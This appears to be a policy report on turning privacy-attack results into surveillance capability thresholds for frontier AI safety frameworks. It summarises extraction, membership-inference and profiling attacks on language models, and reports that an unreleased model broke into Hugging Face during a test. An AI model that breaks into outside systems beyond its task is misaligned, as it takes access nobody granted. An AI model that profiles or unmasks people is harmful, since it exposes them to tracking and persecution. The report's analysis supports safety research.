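# Turning privacy attack results into capability thresholds for AI-enabled surveillance

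## Attack success rates and catastrophic thresholds

AI-enabled surveillance is the use of AI models to identify people, profile them or follow them over time. Two groups do relevant work, mostly without reference to each other. Privacy researchers run attacks in which they give a model data about people and count how often it recovers something those people had withheld, such as the name behind an anonymous account. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, write capability thresholds, which are stated levels of AI ability at which a developer must add safeguards or restrict a model. These thresholds usually cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

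Attack results alone are not enough to set a threshold. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent correctly identified 226 of 338 test accounts (67%) at 90% precision. This does not show whether the model behind the agent would let a government track its critics across a whole country. The figure might be alarming or close to irrelevant, depending on facts that the researchers had no reason to collect.

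### The basic measures

In a hypothetical test on 100 people, 10 belong to a banned trade union. An attack reads what all 100 have posted online and flags 12 as members. Eight of those 12 are members and four are not.

| Measure | Meaning | In the invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the population that belongs to the group sought, before any test | 10 of 100, or 10% |
| Recall | Of the people the attack should find, the share it correctly finds | 8 of 10, or 80% |
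| Precision | Share of the returned answers that are correct | 8 of 12, or 67% |
| False positive rate | Of the people the attack should not flag, the share it flags | 4 of 90, or 4.4% |

Much of the technical literature calls recall the "true positive rate". The quantity is the same.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated aim on a test set, so it depends on what that aim is. If the aim is to find members, the rate is 80%, because the attack flags eight of the ten members. If the aim is to classify each of the 100 people correctly, the rate is 94%, because the attack also correctly leaves 86 non-members unflagged. But an attack that flagged nobody would score 90% on this second measure, since 90 of the 100 people are not members.

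A success rate is an estimate, and readers need to know what it estimates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues this for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to comply with requests it ought to refuse. It says a success rate has a definite meaning only given a criterion for success, a set of goals the attacker might have, and the conditions under which the attacker works. It gives the analogy of a drug trial, where nobody would rank a new treatment above an old one by comparing two-year survival under the new with three-year survival under the old. The paper's examples are not privacy attacks, but the argument applies to them with little change, since privacy papers also differ in what they count as a success and in what they give the attacker beforehand.

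Precision has a further complication, which is that it moves with the base rate even when the attack stays the same. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate:

Precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

With the numbers above, precision is 67%. If 50 of the 100 people were union members, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, precision would be about 95%. The attack would be no better, but precision would rise because there would be more members to find and fewer non-members to flag by mistake.

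### Why privacy research counts individuals

Differential privacy, the field's best-known formal definition, protects one person at a time. It is a requirement on any procedure that publishes results from a data set, and is usually met by adding random noise. In a talk on guidelines that NIST, the US standards institute, finalised in March 2025, Near, Darais and colleagues explained it informally as meaning that the outcome is equally likely whether or not a person contributes their data. The exact definition allows a small difference in probability. If two data sets differ only in one person's record, the probability of getting any given result from one may be at most e^ε times the probability of getting it from the other, where the publisher chooses the number ε. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so an observer of the result learns almost nothing about whether that person's record was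 included.

The definition of differential privacy deliberately excludes harm that does not depend on a person's own record. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) gives the example of Rick, a smoker who takes part in a medical study. The study finds that smoking causes lung cancer, and his insurer may raise his premium. Rick is worse off, but his privacy is formally intact because the study would have reached the same finding without him. This exclusion is sensible for medical statistics, but it leaves out much of what matters for surveillance. An official who learns from aggregate data how dissidents tend to write, and then applies the pattern to every citizen, can harm people whose records contributed nothing to that data. According to *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024), the guarantee covers attempts to link a nameless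 record to a name, to isolate one person by comparing statistics, or to establish that someone is in a data set, but not confident guesses about a person's sensitive attributes from population patterns.

Differential privacy protects groups less than individuals. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) explains that a guarantee of ε for one person becomes kε for k people. At ε = 0.1, the bound for a group of ten is a factor of e, about 2.7. For a group of a hundred, the size of a small protest movement, it is e^10, roughly 22,000, which guarantees very little.

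A second reason for counting individuals is that one reliable success is enough to show that a system leaks. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) makes this case most forcefully. Membership inference is an attack that tries to establish whether a given record was in a model's training data. The paper compares two hypothetical versions. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random on everyone else, while attack B is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Their average success rates are identical, but attack B is useless, while attack A is a serious breach for the people it exposes. The same problem appeared in a real attack, which had 60% average accuracy but was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of records it was most confident were members. The paper therefore recommends reporting how many members an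 attack finds at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less.

Much of the field has followed them. *ImpMIA* (2025) presents a true positive rate of 2.76% at a very low false positive rate as a clear gain over a rival attack, which it is by the field's standards. But a severe privacy breach can still be of little use to a surveilling actor such as a secret police force, which has particular people in mind. Attack A exposes whichever 0.1% happen to be vulnerable, and they may not include a single union organiser.

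Some privacy researchers want more evidence of a threat than a few exposed records. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) require an attack to reach 95% precision at a base rate of 10%, against a model good enough to deploy, using resources a real attacker could have. Under conditions like these, they judge membership inference a weak threat. In the invented test, a single false flag among the 90 non-members would lower precision to 8 of 9, or 89%, and the attack would miss the precision requirement. Their review concerns membership inference against classifiers, so it does not show that identifying people from their writing is also a weak threat. Its criteria are still useful here because they are much closer to what a threshold requires than a bare success rate is.

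The third reason is that researchers need to know the right answers to score an attack, and for anonymous people they mostly do not. Lermen and colleagues note that their test sets for the web-searching agent are small because each account needs a verified link to a real identity. For larger sets, they either removed the identifying details from accounts whose owners had published such a link, or split one person's posting history in two and used the attack to match the halves. Neither method yields a random sample of people who are trying to hide.

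### How a frontier framework works

A frontier framework is a developer's published policy for handling the most severe risks from its models. METR, a research organisation that helped originate the idea, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that twelve companies had published one by December 2025, and that nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds.

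The procedure starts with a threat model, which describes who might use AI to do great harm and how. From this, the developer works out what a model would have to be able to do to make that harm possible, and sets that as the capability threshold. Evaluations then test whether models reach the threshold. If one does, the developer must apply a safeguard it named in advance, typically tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), restrictions on use, or a delay to release.

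OpenAI's threshold for biology and chemistry, as quoted by METR, illustrates how these parts fit together. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives a novice with a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model at that level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. METR's example of the evaluation step comes from Anthropic, which ran trials on how much access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, helped novices. Both these trials and privacy tests produce numbers, but in the trials the developer fixed the actor, the task and the point of comparison before measuring anything.

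Developers could in principle base the limit on something other than capabilities. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, compares the options. A limit on the computing power used in training is easy to measure but predicts danger poorly. A limit on risk itself, such as a maximum yearly probability of a given number of deaths, would be the most direct, but nobody can yet estimate those probabilities well for AI. Most frameworks have adopted capability thresholds as a compromise. The Forum concedes that these can fail to account for how people will actually use a system. This is a problem for surveillance because the same tool for searching photographs can be used for a family archive or a police watchlist.

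The harms these frameworks cover are rare and very large. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists four features that make a risk suitable for them: the model adds something beyond existing tools, the harm is severe and widespread (such as economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars), there is a credible path to it, and it could be sudden or irreversible. The last feature explains most of the design. A company can handle ordinary misuse by watching for complaints and fixing problems, but that method fails if the first clear sign of trouble is an outbreak, so the developer has to decide beforehand what it will do. Halting a release is also expensive, which is a reason to reserve it for the worst cases. An unlikely scenario may therefore qualify if it is credible and the damage would be enormous.

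Privacy researchers and developers therefore measure different things. Privacy researchers count the people an attack succeeds against, and a handful can be enough. Developers look for a catastrophic event, or at least an outcome of that scale, and treat a successful attack on one person as evidence about a step towards it.

### What a success rate leaves out

Before a developer could use an attack result in a threshold, someone would have to supply at least six facts.

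- The actor. OpenAI's biological threshold names a novice. A privacy test has a research team playing the attacker, and the team rarely resembles either a stalker or a security ministry, who would do very different things with a 67% success rate.

- The population, meaning how many people the actor searches and how rare the ones sought are. Carlini and colleagues prefer true and false positive rates partly because these do not depend on how common members are, which is often unknown. For comparing attacks that is a virtue. For judging what happens in a country, someone has to put the missing number back.

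- The cost. Jebreel and colleagues grade it by the extra models an attacker must train, the complexity of the method and the number of queries for each record. An attack that a laboratory can afford 300 times may be out of reach at ten million, or it may get cheaper with volume.

- Access to data. The standard membership test gives the attacker the record in question, its correct label and samples from the same source as the training data. A state with a population register may hold far more than researchers assume, and a private group far less.

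- What the actor could already do. Frameworks are concerned with what a model adds, though developers disagree about the starting point. In the versions current in mid-2025, Anthropic measured from 2023 in its initial assessments and Microsoft from whatever was then available, including models anyone can download. Privacy papers do compare new attacks with old ones, but the old one is normally a published algorithm, not the system a police force has already bought.

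- Severity. In a test, success means a correct match. Whether the person behind the match then receives an advertisement or a prison sentence is no part of the score.

A research team could record cost and data access during the experiment with little extra work. Somebody has to choose the actor and the population and defend those choices. Severity is the hardest of these to supply, because surveillance has no agreed unit of harm corresponding to deaths or dollars.

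### Capability and compliance

"Attack success rate" also refers to two different measurements. In most privacy work, it measures whether a model is capable of the task. In the jailbreak studies that Chouldechova and colleagues examine, it measures whether the model complies with the user's request or refuses.

A model's willingness to help with surveillance is a poor guide to its capability. It may refuse every request to unmask an anonymous critic despite being able to do it, or accept every request and return confident plans that would fail in practice. Hussain (2026) found in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* that ChatGPT gave substantive guidance in response to 33 of 55 plainly worded surveillance requests. This result measures compliance and leaves open how well the guidance would work and how much it adds to a web search. In capability tests, refusals can be mistaken for inability.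 In one experiment by Lermen and colleagues on 33 interview transcripts, a single category of 22 cases combines refusals with abstentions, so the nine correct identifications are best read as a lower bound on what the model could do.

An evaluation for a threshold has to measure capability first. METR found that seven of the twelve policies included an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during evaluation, so as not to underestimate them. Refusals should count as a safeguard, because users find ways around them and anyone who obtains the weights, whether stolen or published, can train the refusals away. A developer that scored refusals as inability could conclude that a model needs no safeguards, when the model only seemed incapable because of a safeguard it already had. It is cleaner to run the surveillance task on a version of the model that does not refuse, and then measure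 separately how often the released version refuses.

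## Why surveillance is largely absent from frontier safety frameworks

The frontier safety frameworks published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no capability threshold for surveillance. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a government-backed review of the evidence by independent experts, lists unlawful surveillance among the risks that receive less emphasis. Surveillance is absent partly because the frameworks define severe harm mainly by deaths and financial losses. It is also absent partly because the actors most capable of mass surveillance are governments, which often act within their own laws and are also customers of AI developers.

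### What the frameworks cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two lists of capabilities, and surveillance is on neither. The "Tracked Categories" are capabilities OpenAI tests for before each major release: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). The "Research Categories" are capabilities OpenAI is still working out how to assess, such as sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) and help with nuclear or radiological weapons.

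Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and models that resist human control. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy focuses on chemical and biological weapons and on dangers from highly autonomous AI. Anthropic restricts surveillance separately, through its terms of use. Other developers' policies mostly cover the same dangers, and no large developer appears to have published a surveillance threshold.

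OpenAI's lists may change soon. On 18 August 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It did so because it had found that Astra, its next model, might have reached the framework's highest cyber level, and because another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

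The new version of the Preparedness Framework does not seem to be out yet. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still judged Astra against the existing framework. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentioned work on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, but it is unclear whether this is the same document. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's safety reviews as of 18 November, and no rewritten framework had come to light by then. The April 2025 version is therefore the one to test surveillance against. Hacking and containment prompted the rewrite, so there is no particular reason to expect the new version to cover surveillance.

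### Definitions of severe harm

Frameworks and laws differ in how they define a harm large enough to cover.

| Document | What is severe enough | Position of surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Counts only through the deaths, injuries or losses that follow from it |
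| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Includes "fundamental destabilization of global systems" | Could count if it changed how major states are governed |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind | Not a listed kind of incident |
| EU Code of Practice | Four specified risks, plus any others the developer identifies as systemic | Could enter as a risk to fundamental rights |

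OpenAI deliberately set a high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it leaves lesser harms to its other safety work. This division of labour is reasonable, but if a government used a model to identify every member of an opposition party, and the members only lost their jobs and stopped speaking in public, the harm would probably not meet the threshold.

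Anthropic's wording can more easily cover surveillance because it doesn't depend on a death toll. A permanent surveillance state in a major power might well destabilise global systems. But the wording sets no numerical threshold, so reasonable people could disagree about whether a given scenario qualifies.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, sets a much lower numerical threshold for harm than OpenAI does, but its other conditions are harder for surveillance to meet. It covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or extortion. A secret police force that uses a model to find dissidents oversees it throughout and builds up its files over months rather than in a single incident,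 so the case would fall outside the definition even if hundreds of people died.

The EU Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, leaves the most room to cover surveillance. Its four specified risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. But its first appendix also sets out broader types of risk for developers to consider, including risks to fundamental rights such as privacy and the protection of personal data. A developer that signs the Code should therefore at least consider whether its model creates a systemic surveillance risk, though it can still conclude that the model does not.

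A developer can also use two definitions of catastrophic risk at once. In May, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. The company notes there that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI could therefore include a surveillance threshold in a compliance document without changing its own definition of severe harm.

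### Surveillance against OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI has not published an assessment of surveillance against these criteria, so the assessment below is a reconstruction.

A risk is plausible if someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm. Surveillance meets this criterion because such a pathway is easy to identify. A security service uses a model to link anonymous accounts to names, works out who organises whom, tracks their locations, and arrests them. The experiment by Lermen and colleagues is evidence about the first step. The later steps require no speculation about human behaviour, since police states have already carried them out with informers and paper files.

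The measurability criterion is harder for surveillance to meet. OpenAI requires evaluations that "closely track the potential for the severe harm", and privacy tests do not yet do this because they leave out the actor, the population and most of the other facts that a threshold needs. But the standard is less strict in practice than it sounds. OpenAI's example of a biological evaluation tests whether the model supplies useful information at each of five stages of creating a threat, from the idea to the release, and doesn't require anyone to release a pathogen. A surveillance evaluation could follow the same design, and some of its stages would be easier to score because researchers can check whether the model named the right person. Surveillance fails this criterion today because this work hasn't been done, but there is no obvious reason why it can't be.

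Surveillance could meet OpenAI's severity criterion even if most uses of a people-finding model are harmless, because the criterion requires only one plausible threat model in the capability area that would create severe harm. A government that used such a model to find and kill members of a persecuted minority could cause thousands of deaths. OpenAI does not define "grave injury", so it is unclear whether years in a prison camp would count.

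OpenAI also accepts indirect harm elsewhere. The risk it associates with AI self-improvement is that new capabilities could emerge too quickly for its oversight to keep up, and its "High" cyber threshold concerns an upset in the balance between attackers and defenders. Neither is defined by a number of deaths. By the same reasoning, one could argue that tracking a whole opposition is severe because of what it lets a government do next. One could reply that the damage from runaway AI research might have no upper limit, while the damage from repression in one country does. The worst surveillance scenarios therefore meet the severity criterion, and the more common ones probably don't. A later section discusses ways to state severity without counting deaths.

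OpenAI's "net new" criterion need not rule out surveillance, even though states followed their critics long before AI. The test is whether the outcome was achievable "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" without frontier AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ministry employs 500 analysts who can each follow 20 people, or 10,000 in all. If a model lets each analyst follow 200, the ministry can follow 100,000 people with the same staff. That would be net new because the ministry could not have followed so many people on that budget without the model. A provincial police force or private militia that could never have hired the analysts would also meet the test, as a new threat actor, if a model let it do the same work.

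The choice of baseline also matters. OpenAI's example is the tools available in 2021. Face recognition and commercial location data were already on sale by then, so what they could already do is not new, but language models that can read millions of posts came later. This criterion therefore favours including surveillance more than the other criteria do, provided somebody measures the gain over the baseline.

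The last criterion is that the harm be either instantaneous or irremediable. Surveillance is hardly ever instantaneous, because files grow gradually and the people in them may not find out for years. It is more plausibly irremediable, which in OpenAI's terms means that no feasible measure would prevent the harm once the outcome is realised. A developer can close a customer's account but can't delete the list of names the customer has already made, and a critic whose identity is known to the police cannot become anonymous again. However, people can leave the country, courts can order the destruction of records, and governments can fall. Much depends on whether the institutions that could provide a remedy survive the surveillance, and the criterion is met where they do not.

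All this makes surveillance a weak candidate for a Tracked Category at present, but a fairly strong one for a Research Category. Research Categories need only the potential to "cause or contribute to" severe harm, and OpenAI created them partly for capabilities it cannot yet measure rigorously. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to the research list because nobody can study them fully without classified information, and much of the relevant information about state surveillance is secret too. But OpenAI plans to respond to nuclear risk by consulting the US government, which would be an awkward way to assess a surveillance capability that the same government might want to use.

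### The persuasion precedent

Persuasion is the closest comparable case. OpenAI tracked it in its original framework of December 2023 but removed it in April 2025, saying that persuasion risks do not fit the definition of severe harm. It added that many of them need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", such as standards for labelling where digital content comes from. Someone could make almost the same argument about surveillance, with privacy law in place of content labels.

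OpenAI moved its handling of persuasion to its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, and to its rules for users. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and would monitor for violations after release. This protects against some misuse, but OpenAI gave up its commitment to measure how persuasive a model was before release and to hold it back until the safeguards were good enough. Under a usage policy, a new model could be twice as persuasive as the last one without triggering extra safeguards or a delay.

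Behavioural guidelines also state aims that a model may not meet. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company acknowledged that its current models do not fully reflect the new text.

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. The two companies had access to much the same research, but they reached different conclusions because Google DeepMind was willing to set a threshold for a harm made up of many small effects on many people, a form that much surveillance harm also takes.

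Manipulation had failed OpenAI's own criteria, but it was back in a company framework within a year of the EU Code's publication in July 2025. OpenAI lists all four of the Code's specified risks among the areas that its Frontier Governance Framework covers: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Covering a risk in a governance document is a weaker commitment than tracking it with a threshold, and OpenAI still regards the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. Even so, anyone who wants developers to assess surveillance might get further by asking the EU to specify it as a fifth risk than by arguing about the meaning of "grave injury".

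Surveillance is easier to test than persuasion, because a correct identification stays correct whatever happens afterwards, whereas a change of opinion in an experiment may not last until an election. But surveillance is harder politically, because few governments openly claim a right to manipulate their citizens, while nearly all claim a right to watch some of them.

### Reasons for leaving surveillance out

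Legitimate uses do not rule out a threshold for surveillance, though they would be the most common objection to one. Finding people is usually legal and often good. Police look for missing children, banks look for fraudsters, and journalists work out who is behind a shell company, all with much the same capability. Biology and cybersecurity also have legitimate uses, and OpenAI mentions cures and the protection of vulnerable systems in the same sentences as the risks. A threshold does not ban a capability, and the safeguards it triggers can include fuller access for users the developer has vetted.

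Practically no customer has a lawful reason to build a biological weapon, so a developer can refuse to help anyone with the last step. Surveillance has no equivalent step, because the same search can be lawful or unlawful depending on who runs it and under what authority. Legality is also a poor guide to harm, because the governments most likely to persecute their critics can pass laws that allow it. A threshold restricted to "unlawful surveillance" would therefore miss some of the worst cases. A better threshold would be defined by what happens to people, for instance whether the operation selects them for their political or religious activity.

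Governments are also customers, which is a problem for the usual safeguards as well as for sales. One safeguard OpenAI describes is trust-based access, where the developer releases a dangerous capability only to actors it does not expect to misuse it. For biology, these might be established laboratories. For surveillance, a state agency would easily pass most identity checks, but it may be the actor the threat model describes. The developer would have to judge the agency's conduct, which companies are reluctant to do and governments are reluctant to accept. This may be the strongest practical reason that frameworks leave out surveillance, and it has no easy solution. With a threshold, the company would at least know when it needed to make that judgement.

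A third objection is that older tools already make this surveillance possible, so restricting a frontier model would achieve little. This is probably true in some countries. But it is an empirical claim that the "net new" criterion is meant to test, which is a reason to compare the model with older tools before setting a threshold. A related worry is that a rival would sell the capability anyway. OpenAI already has a rule for this in its tracked categories. It may relax its safeguards if another developer has released a comparable model without them, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. The same rule could apply to surveillance.

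Some people who care about surveillance might prefer to keep it out of safety frameworks, which work partly because they are short. If a developer added surveillance, then discrimination, then fraud, its safety staff would have less time for pandemics, and stopping a release would come to seem like an ordinary business decision. This is a good argument for setting a high bar for new thresholds and against adding a long list of them. It is weaker against adding a single Research Category, which commits the developer only to study the risk, not to halt anything.

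The remaining argument is that usage policies and contracts already prohibit abusive surveillance. Developers should have these anyway, because they are quicker to change than a framework and can deal with harms far below catastrophe. But a prohibition only works if the developer can detect violations and enforce the rule against the customer. A developer can do neither when a model's weights are public, and may have trouble with both when the customer is a government, as Anthropic found in 2026.

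### Anthropic and the US defence department

The Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. By July the two had a $200 million contract, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. In September the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic later said in a court petition that it had agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

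Neither side conceded anything further. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI could give the government an unprecedented amount of information about Americans. He accepted that the military makes operational decisions, and said the two exceptions limited broad areas of use. The department held that it should be able to use a product it had bought for anything the law allows. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, threatened to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label normally associated with foreign adversaries. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the designation followed in March. Anthropic has estimated its lost business at billions of dollars.

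The department issued the designation under two separate laws, and the courts have so far disagreed about them. A federal judge in California struck down one version in August. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge called it "unlawful retaliation" and found no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products. On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other version by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends on what the company does, not why. In the majority's view, the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and covered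 by the contract.

The case is still open. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction. Meanwhile, the department can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but the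 ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

Anthropic evidently considered domestic mass surveillance serious enough to risk a great deal of money over, yet its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for it. The contract term was also weak on its own. It protected only Americans, and according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California*, Anthropic could not see the risks recorded by Claude Gov, the government version of the model, or intervene, as it can with the commercial version. Anthropic might therefore never have known if the department had broken the rule.

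A threshold would not have avoided the conflict and could have made it worse. The appeals court relied partly on Anthropic's statement that it builds restrictions into Claude that stop the model from performing certain tasks, and a safeguard against surveillance would be such a restriction. If the ruling stands, a developer that sells the department a model with that safeguard risks the same designation. The developer could exempt the government version, but then the threshold would not apply to one of the few customers with the data and staff to watch a whole country.

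## Choosing which privacy results are relevant

Setting a surveillance threshold requires evidence about what a model lets someone find out about other people. Much of the privacy research on AI instead measures how much of a model's training data can be recovered from it. For example, a chatbot that recites a stranger's phone number from a web page in its training set is leaking training data. Model-enabled surveillance draws on material supplied at the time of use, as when someone gives the chatbot a stranger's posts and it infers which city she lives in. Most leakage results therefore don't belong in a surveillance estimate, even when the success rate is high.

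### Four questions

| Question | Training-data leakage | Model-enabled surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Whose data is exposed? | People who appear in the training set | Anyone whose posts, photographs or records the user can obtain |
| Where does the information come from? | The model's weights | Material that the user supplies or the model finds |
| Who is the attacker? | Someone who wants whatever the model has stored, or who wants to test one known record | Someone with a particular person or group in mind |
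| What makes the harm grow? | More sensitive or more often repeated training data | A more capable model |

The questions adapt a taxonomy from *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025), which sorts privacy incidents by whose data is exposed, who sees it and what role the model plays. It classes a model that leaks training data as a data store, and a model that profiles strangers as an inference engine or a search engine. It also covers chat logs exposed by a provider's security failure or a court case, and AI agents that pass a user's files to an outsider. A ministry might find such material very useful, but it would add to the ministry's data without changing what the model can do with it.

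The question about what makes harm grow needs care, because larger models also tend to memorise more. A useful test is to imagine that the developer deletes everything about the target from the training set and retrains the model. If the attack would then fail, it was leakage, but if it would still work, the model is getting its answer from something other than the deleted data. This "deletion test" is usually a thought experiment, since retraining a large model is expensive, but researchers can approximate it by checking whether a model has memorised the test data.

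### Extraction and membership inference

Extraction means recovering training text by querying a model. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) demonstrated it on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They generated a large amount of text, picked out 1,800 samples that looked memorised, and asked OpenAI to compare them with the training set. The comparison confirmed that 604 were memorised. Of those, 46 contained individuals' names, not counting people in news stories. Another 32 contained contact details, half for private individuals and half for businesses.

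The GPT-2 extraction result should worry anyone who trains a model on private email, but it is weak evidence about surveillance. The researchers deliberately collected whatever training text they could get from GPT-2 and did not target particular people. The text was already public, and they could find it with ordinary web searches. In their best configuration, 67% of the selected samples were copies of training text. This figure isn't comparable to the 67% of accounts that Lermen and colleagues' agent identified, because the first is a precision and the second is a recall.

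In the same experiments, the largest GPT-2 reproduced every test web address that appeared at least 33 times in its training data, while a version less than a tenth of the size reproduced none without extra help. A rise in success with model size therefore does not by itself show that a result concerns surveillance.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) extracted gigabytes of training data from open and closed models. They also made ChatGPT emit training data at 150 times its normal rate. They concluded that alignment, the training that makes a model behave as its developer intends, does not remove what the model has memorised.

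Researchers have since disagreed about the danger. Mireshghallah and Li argue that verbatim recall of general training data is overrated as a privacy threat, because developers now train on huge, varied data sets and repeat them only a few times. They worry more about fine-tuning, in which someone continues a model's training on a smaller data set. The gigabytes of recovered text are some evidence against their view, though most of that text may not be personal. The disagreement matters little for a surveillance threshold, since neither side claims that an attacker can choose a person and reliably extract their data.

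Membership inference is even further from surveillance. Carlini and colleagues, who compared hypothetical attacks A and B, also introduced a real one, the likelihood ratio attack. The attacker trains many comparison models, half with a given record and half without, and checks which half the target model behaves more like on that record. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 8.4% of the training records in CIFAR-10 and 27.6% in CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images, but only 1.4% in a collection of Wikipedia text.

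*Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) and *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still treat the attack as the state of the art, though the vision paper adds the condition that the attacker has enough comparison models. The original experiments used 256 for most data sets, and nobody is likely to train that many copies of a frontier model to find out whether its training data included one blog post.

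A surveilling actor would learn little from even a perfect membership attack, because they must already hold the record and learn only whether the model trained on it. That knowledge is damaging if the training set consists of patient records from an HIV clinic. But when a model is trained on much of the public web, the attacker learns only that a post was online, which they already knew.

### Attribute inference and profiling

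A literature search for "attribute inference" will return two meanings of the term. In older work it means recovering part of a training record, and *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) still uses it that way. In this report, it means working out someone's personal characteristics from material given to the model, which is a form of surveillance.

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues tested how well nine language models could guess personal details from 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. They labelled the users' age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income by hand, and compared the models' guesses with those labels. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct and the right answer among its top three guesses 95.2% of the time. In one of the paper's examples, a user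 complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 places the user in Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

The labelling took the researchers about 112 hours. They estimate that the models did the equivalent work 240 times faster and at a hundredth of the cost. Accuracy rose with model size, from 51% for the smallest Llama 2 model to 66% for the largest. A check for memorisation found only a few common quotations and web addresses, so the result appears to pass the deletion test. After a commercial tool had masked explicit mentions of places, names and dates, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

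GPT-4's 85.5% accuracy covers only facts that a careful human reader could already find. Eight characteristics for 520 people make 4,160 possible answers, and accuracy was measured on the 1,066, about a quarter, that the labellers were confident enough to supply. The 85.5% is therefore not a share of people, or of everything one might want to know about them. The comments also came from 381 forums that the researchers chose because people were likely to discuss personal matters there. A ministry that ran GPT-4 over every account in a country would find many from which it could infer nothing.

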